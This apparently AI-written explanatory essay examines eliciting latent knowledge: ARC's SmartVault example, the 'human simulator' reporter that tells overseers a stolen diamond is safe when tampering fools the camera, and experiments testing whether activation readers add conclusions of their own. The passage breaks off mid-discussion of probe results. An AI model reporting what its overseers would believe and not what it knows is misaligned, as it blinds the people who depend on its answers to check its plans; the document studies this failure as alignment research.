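# Whether a capable reporter needs its own honesty guarantee

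## What is a reporter, and why can its answers not simply be graded?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to answer questions using what it knows, including when people cannot check the answers. The problem arises because a neural network that learns to forecast events may work out facts that never appear in its forecasts. The term comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

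ARC describes the target as "straightforward" questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. The question of whether an alien form of life has moral value is not straightforward, because people may lack the concepts to say what a correct answer would be.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu develop the problem through the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates them.

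The predictor is the central part of that system, and it is the network whose knowledge people want. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions that lead to footage people would rate highly.

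Some of those actions protect the diamond, while others only preserve the camera's picture of it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the example with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. If the photograph is good enough, the predicted footage matches that of an undisturbed vault, so the plan gets the same rating and the search has no basis for rejecting it. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat them all, and partly because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

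The predictor, however, has to take the photograph into account to forecast a steady image of a diamond that has left the building. Its latent state, the internal values it computes on the way to its prediction, therefore carries information that the footage lacks. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge rather than defining it formally. One sign is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and is the reason the predictions come out right.

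The reporter takes a question and the latent state and returns an answer. In the basic design it is a second output attached to the predictor, so it can use what the predictor has already computed. If the reporter answers "no" when the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

An appendix to the report makes this concrete with a variational autoencoder, a type of network that compresses what it models into a vector of numbers, *z*. Write *b* for the footage before the vault acts, *a* for the actions and *f* for the footage afterwards. The network learns three distributions:

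- p(*z* | *b*, *a*), its expectation of what will happen
- p(*z* | *b*, *a*, *f*), its view of what did happen once it has the later footage
- p(*f* | *z*), the footage that a given *z* would produce.

Training penalises the gap between the first two, and penalises the network for giving the real footage a low probability. The reporter is a function R(*q*, *z*) of a question *q* and a latent vector *z*. To train it, a person looks at *b*, *a* and *f* and asks a question that seems to have an unambiguous answer. The reporter answers using a *z* drawn from the second distribution, and the person's judgement of that answer sets the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Because the person judges from footage and actions, the contents of the room affect the loss only as far as the person can infer them.

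### Two reporters with the same score

People cannot reliably grade answers about tampering they cannot detect, so the obvious strategy is to train the reporter only on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anyone to spot, and people label only the questions they can answer confidently. The hope is that a reporter trained this way will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already understands the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that understanding into human terms.

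To see how it could fail, they suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows in which the probability of each variable depends on those that point to it. Knowing some of the variables lets one infer the rest. The two nets describe the world with different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each position in space, while the human's might have a single variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

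Suppose a robber covers the lens with a flawless photograph, takes the diamond and leaves. The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond on its pedestal. A reporter could answer the owner's question in two ways.

A direct translator maps what the predictor has inferred into human concepts. It reads the predictor's position variables, finds that the diamond is in a bag being carried down the street, sets the human's location variable to "inside a robber's pack", and answers "no". It does not use the footage or consider what the owner would conclude from it.

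A human simulator works out what a person would believe from the observations and gives that as its answer. It takes only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the latent state. A person would see the diamond throughout the footage and find the actions too complicated to suggest anything in particular, so the simulator sets the location variable to "inside the SmartVault" and answers "yes".

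The notation in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* shows why the human simulator is blind here. Let *s* range over the states of the world that a person can conceive of, and let O(*s*) be what the person would observe in state *s*. After observing ω, an idealised person answers question *q* with

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)).

In words, the person works out how probable each state is given the observations, and reads the answer off those probabilities. A human simulator computes this function with the predicted footage in place of ω. The latent state affects the calculation only through the observations, so two latent states that yield the same observations must get the same answer. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that produce identical footage, one with the diamond on its pedestal and one without. Asked whether the diamond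 is on its pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" for both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

The table applies the two reporters to four episodes. The question each time is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Episode | True answer | Label a person would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
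| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a crooked photograph | No | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a flawless photograph | No | Yes, or no label | No | Yes |

The first three episodes can go into the training set. Both reporters match every label there, so they have the same loss, and adding a million more episodes of the same sorts would not change that. Their answers differ only in the fourth episode, where the person watching cannot supply the right label. Leaving that episode out keeps their losses equal, while labelling it "yes" gives the human simulator the lower loss.

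Mistakes in the labels have the same effect, because a human simulator copies the mistake and a direct translator is penalised for the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a secondary difficulty. Training could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, and a reporter that needs just 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The discussion of *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds a less obvious source of bias. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a reporter that has to match a person's wording needs a fairly good model of how the person thinks, so even accurate labels may reward modelling the person.

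Better-informed labellers make it easier to distinguish a reporter that imitates a human observer from a direct translator. Suppose that people could find a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. A trusted operator thinks of three, builds a plan around one of them and labels the result. An observer who happens to check three others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer is penalised, while the direct translator is not. But training could still produce a reporter that imitates someone who checks for every trick people could think of, and that reporter would also match the operator's labels. It would fail only when an attack relies on something missing from human understanding, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts memory under innocent-looking conditions. No human operator could deliberately stage that attack for the training set.

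AI assistants might extend human understanding until it covers such effects. Christiano and colleagues reply that this could take far more computation than training the predictor did. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They want a method that adds only a little to the computation the predictor needs. They claim only that nobody has shown that every such gap must close.

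Training may or may not produce a human simulator, and we can't tell which from the score. The outcome depends on the training process's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on one function rather than another when both fit the data equally well. We can't tell from the labels which function that bias favors.

### Why one coherent failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues do not accept that risk, though an engineer might if the strategy worked in most trials. They want a training strategy with no plausible counterexample, and they look for one through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data reason. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad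 reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If that argument fails, the builder must propose a new strategy.

A breaker's case of this kind is a worst-case counterexample. It need not be likely, but it must be coherent and the failure must be plain. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. Answering that the diamond is still there would be unambiguously wrong if the diamond were missing, but not if someone had replaced its atoms one at a time over many years. Christiano and colleagues also set aside contrived reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", arguing that ordinary methods of favouring simpler functions would deal with them.

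Christiano described the same approach earlier in *My research methodology*, which gives an example of a story that turned out to be impossible. He had imagined a model that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level, but the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. A revised version, in which the model reasons about some things more coarsely but still in unfamiliar terms, was plausible and still counted against the proposal. The breaker's stories can therefore be refuted, although the standard of plausibility remains a matter of judgement.

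The argument for so strict a test is that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work up to roughly human ability and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Success in trials would be weak evidence that the method will keep working beyond that point, because the trials take place while people can still check the answers. An honesty guarantee is therefore a reason to expect that a component will not contradict what it knows, even outside the training data and where nobody can check its answers.

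Some researchers object that no real network reasons by clean inference in a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they expect a messy predictor to do some inference of that kind, among other things, and see no reason why the messiness would make honest reporting easier. They suggest it might delay a method's failure. As a caricature, a method that breaks at 10⁹ parameters in the clean case might work until 10¹² in a messy one. This seems a fair defence of using the test to reject guarantees, but it includes no estimate of how often a rejected method would fail in practice, and a method that fails the test can still be worth using.

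Every approach ARC knew of in 2021 had a counterexample by this standard, although Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. ARC's priorities have since changed. A later post by one ARC researcher describes a plan to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would behave catastrophically, and the plan it describes doesn't include a reporter.

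The 2021 analysis treats a good reporter as a translator. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's model. The predictor draws all the conclusions, and the reporter restates them. But training selects a reporter for its answers and leaves open how it reaches them. Even the human simulator does more than translate, since it makes its own inference, and a more capable reporter might reason better than the people it answers. It could then reach conclusions about the diamond that the predictor never drew, and a faithful translation of the predictor's latent state would no longer cover all of the reporter's conclusions. Would such a reporter need its own honesty guarantee, and if another model had to supply it, what would guarantee that model's honesty?

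## When is a reporter translating, and when is it reasoning for itself?

A reporter translates when it puts what the predictor has already worked out into human terms, and reasons for itself when it reaches a conclusion the predictor did not. Extreme cases are easy to tell apart, but a general rule is hard to find.

### The guard's key

Suppose two variables in the predictor's latent state describe a night at the SmartVault. K records that someone used a guard's key at 02:00, and V records that the vault opened at 02:00. The predictor uses K to forecast that the light on the key reader will flash, and V to forecast that the door will be ajar. It never combines them. When the owner asks who opened the vault, the reporter reads both variables and answers that the guard did.

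The predictor supplied both premises, but the answer also assumes that guards carry their own keys, that this key opens the vault, and that two events in the same minute are probably related. Neither variable contains these assumptions. The reporter learned them in training and stores them in its own parameters. If G is the statement that the guard opened the vault, the reporter needs P(G | K, V), but the latent state supplies only K and V. If a thief had stolen the key, K and V would look the same and G would be false.

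The conclusion seems to be the reporter's own, and an owner who took it for the predictor's could be misled. Suppose a third variable records that the guard went home at midnight, and the predictor uses it to forecast an empty chair at the front desk. A reporter that overlooks this variable still names the guard. The owner would then believe that the predictor's information implicates the guard, when it suggests he wasn't involved. A faithful answer, one that reports what the latent state contains about the question, would mention the key, the open vault and the guard's departure without drawing a conclusion.

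A direct translator has to combine facts as well as restate them. The translator that Christiano and colleagues describe locates the diamond by searching the predictor's position variables and matching the result to a human description. The predictor may store the coordinates of the diamond and of the vault's walls without comparing them. In that case, only the reporter combines them to conclude that the diamond is inside the vault, which is exactly the sort of question that ELK is meant to answer.

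One difference is that the coordinates and the meaning of "inside" determine where the diamond is, while K and V do not determine who opened the vault. This suggests the rule that an answer is a translation if it follows from the latent state and the meanings of the words. The rule classifies these two examples correctly, but it counts too many other answers as translations. Suppose the vault's lock displays a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, and the predictor's latent state contains the number. The two primes follow from it, but nobody would say that the predictor knows them.

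Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), on what the study of computing time and memory can offer philosophy, raises the same puzzle with smaller numbers. A person can know that 1591 = 43 × 37 and yet, in another sense, not know the prime factors of 1591. Aaronson suggests asking which whole families of questions someone can answer quickly, rather than asking about single questions. For example, a person may have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

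He concedes that one question can belong to several families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of a hard problem about large numbers and of a very easy one about large numbers that end in 0. Similarly, the guard question belongs to both the family "Whose key was in use when the vault opened?" and the family "Who opened the vault?" K and V are enough to answer the first but not the second, which includes the nights with stolen keys.

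Christiano and colleagues also have no general rule for telling when a reporter is translating. They think of direct translation as two functions, one from the predictor's variables to reality and the next from reality to the human's variables. In a footnote, they admit that they have no precise way to specify these functions or even to say why they should exist. They can still use their method, because a counterexample needs only one case in which the right translation is clear.

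### Better inference in the human Bayes net

One of their counterexamples is a reporter that does almost all of its own reasoning. It is a refined version of the original human simulator, which filled in the human's Bayes net (a network of linked variables) as a human observer would, oversights included. Labels from a trusted operator would penalise those oversights.

The improved reporter no longer copies them. From the predictor it takes the opening footage *b*, the actions *a* and the predicted footage *f*, and it estimates

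P(*h* | *b*, *a*, *f*)

as well as it can, where *h* stands for all the variables in the human's net. It then reads the answer off *h*. In effect, it reasons with human concepts but does so better than any human.

The operator's labels do not expose this reporter, because no example in the training set favours the direct translator over it. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal despite the tampering, it must have identified the weakness that the operator used. A reporter that reasons as well as it can within human concepts will then identify the weakness too, because the operator found it using those concepts. If the predictor does not identify the weakness, the direct translator has nothing to translate and also gets the answer wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that the argument has subtleties that this version omits.

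The first version of the counterexample assumed the reporter could infer *h* perfectly, which is not feasible. An operator could type a message and encrypt it on camera, and recovering the text from the footage could take exponentially long. The final version therefore assumes only that the reporter does the best inference it can. Making this fully precise would still require specifying an inference algorithm.

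The builder has some hope if inference is not assumed to be perfect. If the training set contained problems that the predictor had solved but that were too hard for the reporter to solve again from the footage, the direct translator would have the lower loss, because it could reuse the predictor's work. Building such a training set would require inference problems that can be made as hard as necessary. Encryption does not provide them, because the predictor may well be unable to decrypt a ciphertext that the reporter cannot decrypt.

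The reporter still fails against an attack that human concepts cannot describe, such as the transistor effect. According to a footnote, it would probably infer that a human operator who triggered such an effect had almost certainly done so by accident and would be as surprised as anyone watching. A reporter that has learned to give the operator's answers would therefore answer, as this unsuspecting operator would, that the diamond is safe.

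Here the reporter is much more clearly reasoning for itself than in the guard example. It takes only the footage and the actions from the latent state and works out everything else. It also reports exactly what it has concluded. Its conclusion is wrong because it lacks the concepts to explain the attack and never reads the variables the predictor uses to represent the attack.

### When the predictor counts as knowing something

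Another approach is to check whether the predictor already knew the fact that the reporter states. If it did, the reporter is translating; otherwise, the reporter has added the fact. Christiano and colleagues describe seven features that together strongly suggest that a model which gave answer A knew that a different answer, A′, was better. The table applies them to the question "Did the guard open the vault?" on a night when he did, so A is "no" and A′ is "yes".

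| Feature | Guard example |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world, on this input and in the relevant training examples | Present |
| A and A′ are very different answers | Present |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Present: the guard would leave his desk and walk to the vault |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words, and answers correctly where people can judge | Assumed |
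| The fact matters to the loss, so that the best forecast would change if the fact were different | Present only if some camera would show the guard |
| Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this is causally responsible for a lower loss | Absent: K tracks the key and V tracks the vault |
| On this input, that same feature makes the forecast fit the real world much better than a world in which A were the better answer | Absent |

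K tracks the key and not the guard, even though guards nearly always have their keys with them, because only the correlation with the key meets the demand for a causal role. K lowers the loss by helping to forecast the light on the key reader, which flashes the same way for a thief. K's correlation with the guard doesn't improve that forecast. By this standard, the predictor did not know that the guard opened the vault, and the reporter added that conclusion.

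The result reverses if we put a second camera in the corridor and the predictor, to forecast what it will show, computes a number that is high only when K and V both hold. When the number is high, the forecast shows the guard walking out at 02:05. The number tracks whether the guard opened the vault, and this improves the forecasts. A reporter that reads this number is translating. The owner hears the same sentence in both versions, so the owner can't tell from the answer alone where the conclusion came from.

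Some cases fall in between. Suppose K and V each separately make the guard's figure in the corridor more probable, and the predictor simply adds their contributions. The sum is highest on nights when both hold, and it improves the forecast, so one could call it a feature that tracks the guard. One could also say that the predictor encodes two clues but no conclusion drawn from them. The criteria do not specify how directly a network must encode a fact for the encoding to count as a feature, so they do not decide the case.

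The features also give an awkward result for the theft that motivated the problem. Once a flawless photograph covers the lens, the footage looks the same whether the diamond is behind the photograph or gone. The predictor gains nothing by tracking the diamond that night, so the last feature in the table may be absent for the question "Is the diamond still there?" It can still be present for "Has someone tampered with the camera?" This matters less than it might appear to, because a variable that tracks the diamond on other nights may well still track it on this one. Christiano and colleagues also do not offer the features as necessary conditions for knowledge. They leave disputed cases to human judgement and do not expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem.

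The causal requirement later became a research problem in itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a plan for ELK with three difficult parts: formalising what an explanation is, finding sufficiently specific explanations of a model's important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour occurs "because of" a given explanation. The post's outlook on the first and third parts is fairly hopeful, and it treats the search for explanations as the main technical risk. A working check of the third kind could show whether the guard appears in the forecast because of a mechanism that represents him opening the vault.

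### The waterfall and the chess player

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about what a physical process computes. The waterfall argument, versions of which come from Hilary Putnam and John Searle, is meant to show that a computation has only the meaning that an outside observer gives it.

Each initial state of a waterfall leads to a different final state. Suppose the initial states *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ lead to *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, and we want the waterfall to compute a function that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. We label the initial states 1, 2 and 3, and we label *t*₁ as "3", *t*₂ as "1" and *t*₃ as "2". Under these labels, the waterfall computes the function. The same method works for any number of states and any one-to-one function between them, including one that represents a chess program. On this view, the waterfall plays chess as much as a computer does.

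Aaronson replies that getting a chess move out of the waterfall would require an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another for reading a good move from the final state. Writing the labels in the small example already required the finished table of answers. For chess, Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these procedures would have to solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one, with similar time and memory needs, that does not. If he is right, the interpreter chooses the moves without any help from the waterfall.

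Complexity theorists had already met a version of this problem when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The natural definition counts a problem in P as hardest if a solver given instant answers to it could solve every other problem in P in polynomial time. But a solver with polynomial time can ignore those answers and do all the work itself, so every problem in P meets the definition. Theorists therefore weakened the solver. One popular definition allows it only about log *n* bits of working memory for an input of *n* bits, which theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, is too little to solve every problem in P. Aaronson concludes more generally that claiming one computation amounts to another has content only if translating between them takes less computing power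 than solving either problem.

His conjecture suggests testing a reporter by removing the latent state and asking whether a reporter with similar resources could answer equally well. The reporter that does its best inference in the human Bayes net still can, as long as it keeps the footage and the actions, so the test correctly shows that it was not reading the predictor's other variables. The reporter in the guard example cannot, because without K it has no record that anyone used a key, so the test groups it with the translators. This is the wrong result for our purpose, because the test only detects when the latent state contributes nothing to the answer, and in the guard example the latent state contributes the premises but lacks the conclusion.

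Weakening the reporter does not separate translation from reasoning either. The guard inference takes a single step, while an honest translation may have to search a vast number of positions, so no limit on the reporter's size divides the two. Complexity theory is also hard to apply to single questions, because it describes how the work grows as problems get larger. By that measure, even perfect play on an ordinary chessboard, at perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, takes constant time. Aaronson answers that such absurd constants are rare in practice. That may be a fair defence for chess, but an owner with one question about one guard has no family of growing problems for the theory to describe.

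### Interpretations that make the teacher right

A reporter can also base every answer on the latent state, accurately state what it finds there, and still mislead because it has attached the wrong meanings to the words. We can describe this in logic by treating the human teacher's training answers as a set of sentences, the predictor's variables as the objects those sentences are about, and the reporter as a dictionary that links words to variables. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the teacher's sentences true.

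There may be many such dictionaries, only one of them intended. Another might link "diamond" to the variables that the predictor uses for eggs, if diamonds and eggs happen to behave alike in the training episodes. The larger the predictor is relative to the set of answers, the more of these accidental matches are likely. An interpreter between two people can be corrected by both, but the reporter is corrected only by the teacher. If the teacher gives a wrong answer, training will favor a dictionary that makes that answer true.

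More answers and a penalty on complicated dictionaries would remove many of the accidental matches. But they might not remove a reporter that first works out what the teacher would say and then builds a dictionary under which the latent state makes that statement true. Gödel's completeness theorem gives some support to the idea that this is possible. It implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true of some collection of objects under some reading of the words, and logicians have procedures for building examples.

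The theorem is too weak to support the argument, though, because a logician may choose the objects, while a reporter has to use whatever variables the predictor contains. A reporter that kept one dictionary for all episodes would also have to get an acceptable answer from each new latent state, and the theorem does not guarantee that any unintended dictionary would do so. The worry is most serious for a reporter that can write a new dictionary for each question. That reporter is like the person labelling the waterfall, and Aaronson's test catches it because its output comes entirely from the expected answer and would be the same without the latent state.

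A reporter with a wrong but fixed dictionary passes the test. If it consults the egg variables when someone asks about the diamond, its answer depends entirely on the latent state, and it may do no reasoning at all. In the guard example, this kind of mistake differs little from an inference. The reporter follows the rule "answer yes if K and V both hold". We can describe it as reading two facts and inferring a third, or as looking up whether someone used the guard's key when the vault opened, because that is what "the guard opened the vault" means in its dictionary. Both descriptions fit the same parameters and the same answers, including the wrong answer on the night of the stolen key. That answer is wrong because the owner was asking about a person.

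So neither argument sharply separates translating from reasoning, and examining the reporter alone could not do so. Switching K off inside the predictor and rerunning the rest of the computation tells us more. In the original example, the reporter stops naming the guard but no forecast about the guard changes, so the reporter added the conclusion under either description. In the corridor camera example, the guard also disappears from the forecast, but only on nights when the vault opened. This is evidence that the predictor had combined the two facts. If the predictor merely adds the contributions of K and V, switching K off lowers the score for the guard's figure by the same amount whether or not the vault opened, and whether to call the result a conclusion remains a matter of choice.

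## Do trained readers of a network add conclusions of their own?

Experiments on language models show that readers add content of their own, most clearly when they have relevant information that the network under study lacks. A language model is a predictor because it learns to forecast text, and researchers usually call its latent state its activations. A reader is any system that turns those activations into a statement. Some readers are themselves language models and answer questions in English, as a reporter would. Others are probes, which are small statistical models that output a number or pick from a list.

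To find out what a reader contributes, researchers can remove the activations and check whether its score falls. They can also give the predictor and the reader different knowledge and check which one's knowledge appears in the reader's answers.

### The reader without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two kinds of reader. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a language model on questions and answers about activations, and feeds it the activations for a whole passage. Patchscopes copies the activation for a single token (a word or part of a word) into a language model and asks it to complete a sentence such as "The name of the city is". Patchscopes makes one attempt for each layer of the reader, and is usually scored as correct if any attempt contains the right answer.

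The task was to retrieve simple facts. For example, the predictor reads a text that mentions the United States, and the reader has to name that country's currency. Li and colleagues used the same model in both roles, and a reader built from a different model did far worse. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activations.

With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% over six categories of fact, Patchscopes 38% and the control 64%. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 61%, 27% and 68%. If the readers had drawn on something in the activations beyond the text, they should have beaten the control. With Llama, LIT beat the control on athletes' positions (66% against 59%) and sports (84% against 76%), but it trailed by a wider margin on the countries that foods come from (45% against 58%).

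The control shows that a model can pass this test without activations, but not how LIT passed it, since LIT never received the text. To check whether the text could be recovered from the activations, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct it, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy scored 82% on currencies and 59% on foods, compared with LIT's 79% and 45%. LIT still led by eight points in both athlete categories. LIT could therefore have earned most of its score by reconstructing the text and answering from general knowledge, though the athlete results may reflect something more. A SmartVault reporter that worked this way would reason from the camera footage alone, as the human simulator does.

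Readers trained on more varied data face the same difficulty. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about activations and tested them on tasks far from their training data. Adding classification tasks and a task of predicting the surrounding text to the training consistently improved the results. In one demonstration, the predictor plays a version of Taboo in which it must lead the user to a secret word ("tree") without saying it. The reader reveals both the word and the predictor's goal.

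The secret word never appears in the conversation, so this looks like information from inside the predictor. But the game works only if a listener can guess the word from the hints, so a reader that reconstructed enough of them could guess it too. A fair control would give the same hints to a model without access to the predictor's activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and lists it among the reasons such readers are hard to evaluate. A reader can perform as well as a hypothetical true oracle by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from it. The standard training may encourage this, since one of its three parts trains the reader to predict the tokens before or after a run of activations. The proposed improvements include better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injection of the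 activations into the reader. These changes may help a reader extract more, but if its score rises, researchers would still need a text-only control to tell where the extra answers came from.

### People who do not exist

A reader's general knowledge is hard to separate from the predictor's when both were trained on much the same internet text. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the predictor, but not the reader, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The reader could then answer correctly only by extracting the facts from the predictor's activations or by guessing.

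In the first version of the data, the attributes matched the associations of each person's name, so they were easy to guess. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the control without activations. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people to break the link with their names, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. The third version used invented attributes. Both kinds of reader scored zero on all six attributes, although a separate check confirmed that the predictor had learned them.

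When the readers were applied to a predictor trained on the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, even though the predictor had never learned the original facts. The readers seem to have recovered a name from the activations and then described what a person with that name would probably be like.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement by training the reader on the invented people and pairing it with an ordinary Llama predictor that had not been trained on them. A faithful reader should score zero, because the predictor contains no information about these people. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. If this test used the same short lists of possible answers as the related test below (at most ten per attribute), some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But those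 guesses would also have come from the reader, since the predictor had learned no facts about these people.

In the related test, both models had learned about the invented people. Averaging the published scores over the six attributes gives LIT 24% when the predictor had learned about these people and 27% when it had not, and gives Patchscopes 35% and 37%. The two tests may not be perfectly comparable, but there is no sign that the predictor's knowledge helped either reader.

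This case resembles the example of the guard's key, with a name in place of the key, except that here the reader recalls a fact without having to infer it. The scores don't measure the readers' confidence, so someone who saw only the answers would have had no warning that they did not come from the predictor. The readers had 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would be more or less faithful.

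### Two atomic numbers and a list of clues

A stronger reader can infer more from fragments. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, compared a direct reading of activations with the answers of two language models that interpreted the same reading.

The calculations studied leave no trace in the text. A model receives a question such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", followed by a row of dots or a counting sequence, and must then answer immediately. The extra tokens are unrelated to the question, but they help the model answer correctly. Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, answered 27.3% of such questions correctly without them and 35.6% with a counting sequence of length 50.

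To see what the model computes over the dots, Brauer and colleagues used a method that requires no training. They applied the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer to score every token in the vocabulary. They then subtracted each token's average score across all the questions, summed the results over layers and positions, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

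They then measured recovery in two ways. The direct match checks whether the hidden values are among the top two tokens of the relevant type. For the second measure, a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6) gets the 50 tokens and their scores, but not the original question, and guesses what the model was thinking about. The table shows how often each method recovered the hidden values, as a percentage of the questions that the predictor answered correctly.

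| Task | Predictor | Direct match | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Add two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Add two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Give a letter from the name of a city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Give a letter from the name of a city or element | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
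| Solve a chain of equations with nonsense names | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The largest gap is 47 points, for Sonnet on DeepSeek's sums of two atomic numbers. One sample list shows how a judge might close it. The Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium" appear near the top. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93 can pick out the right pair, even if other numbers rank higher. The judges gained almost nothing on the equations, which contain no such clues.

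In one of two controls on the atomic numbers, Brauer and colleagues kept only the numbers in each list. Sonnet's score fell from 82.3% to 36.4% on DeepSeek and from 90.0% to 73.1% on Kimi. These scores were about the same as the direct match's, so Sonnet's advantage had come from the words in the lists.

In the other control, Brauer and colleagues kept the words and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek and 28.2% for Kimi. They conclude from the two controls that the judge selects candidates from the list rather than generating them. The drop from 82.3% to 39.2% on DeepSeek supports this, but the cases where Sonnet still succeeded count against it. With the correct numbers removed, Sonnet must usually have worked them out from what was left, most likely by recalling the atomic numbers of the elements named.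 Its 39.2% on DeepSeek is higher than the direct match on the complete list. However, a number spelled out as a word, such as the Chinese for "number five" in the sample list, may have survived the replacement.

Sonnet was certainly using the list, because its score on one set of DeepSeek sums fell from 82.4% to zero when it received the list from a different question. But the element names come from the question, and the predictor has to recall the atomic numbers. A judge that turns "boron" into 5 is doing that step itself, and it would give the same answer even if the predictor had failed to do it.

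There is separate evidence here that the predictor did recall the numbers. Brauer and colleagues copied stored values from one question into another that shared one of its two elements, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the first question's answer. DeepSeek had 53 filler positions, and the first number was readable at 12 of them. Copying only those 12 moved the answer 93% as far as copying all 53. This is the kind of intervention inside the predictor that the guard example showed was needed.

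The questions that DeepSeek got wrong are even closer to the guard example. In one set of these, both atomic numbers were among the top two numbers 55.4% of the time. The sum was there only 2.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% when DeepSeek answered correctly. DeepSeek apparently recalled the two numbers but failed to add them. Brauer and colleagues asked the judges only for the two numbers. A judge asked for the sum could easily have added them and reported a total that the predictor never reached.

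### Whose drawing does the probe predict?

Although simple probes seem less likely to add anything because they have no general knowledge, what they learn from examples can fill gaps in the activations. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) tested for this by using one model's activations to predict another model's behaviour.

Eight text-only language models wrote short programs that draw pictures on a grid of 24 by 24 cells. The prompts, such as one for a yellow sun on a blue background, left much of the layout open. Before a model wrote any code, a linear regression probe used the model's activations to predict a coarse map of 36 squares showing how often the model drew in each square over repeated attempts.

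Nedungadi and colleagues scored the probe by R², the share of the map's variation that it explains. For all eight models, it scored higher than the same regression given only the words of the prompt, by an average of 0.164. This could suggest that each model forms a plan before it draws.

They then trained probes to predict every model's drawings from every other model's activations. If the activations held a model's own plan, they should predict that model's drawings best. This was true of only one model in eight. The average advantage of a model's own drawings was 0.015, and for one model it was slightly negative.

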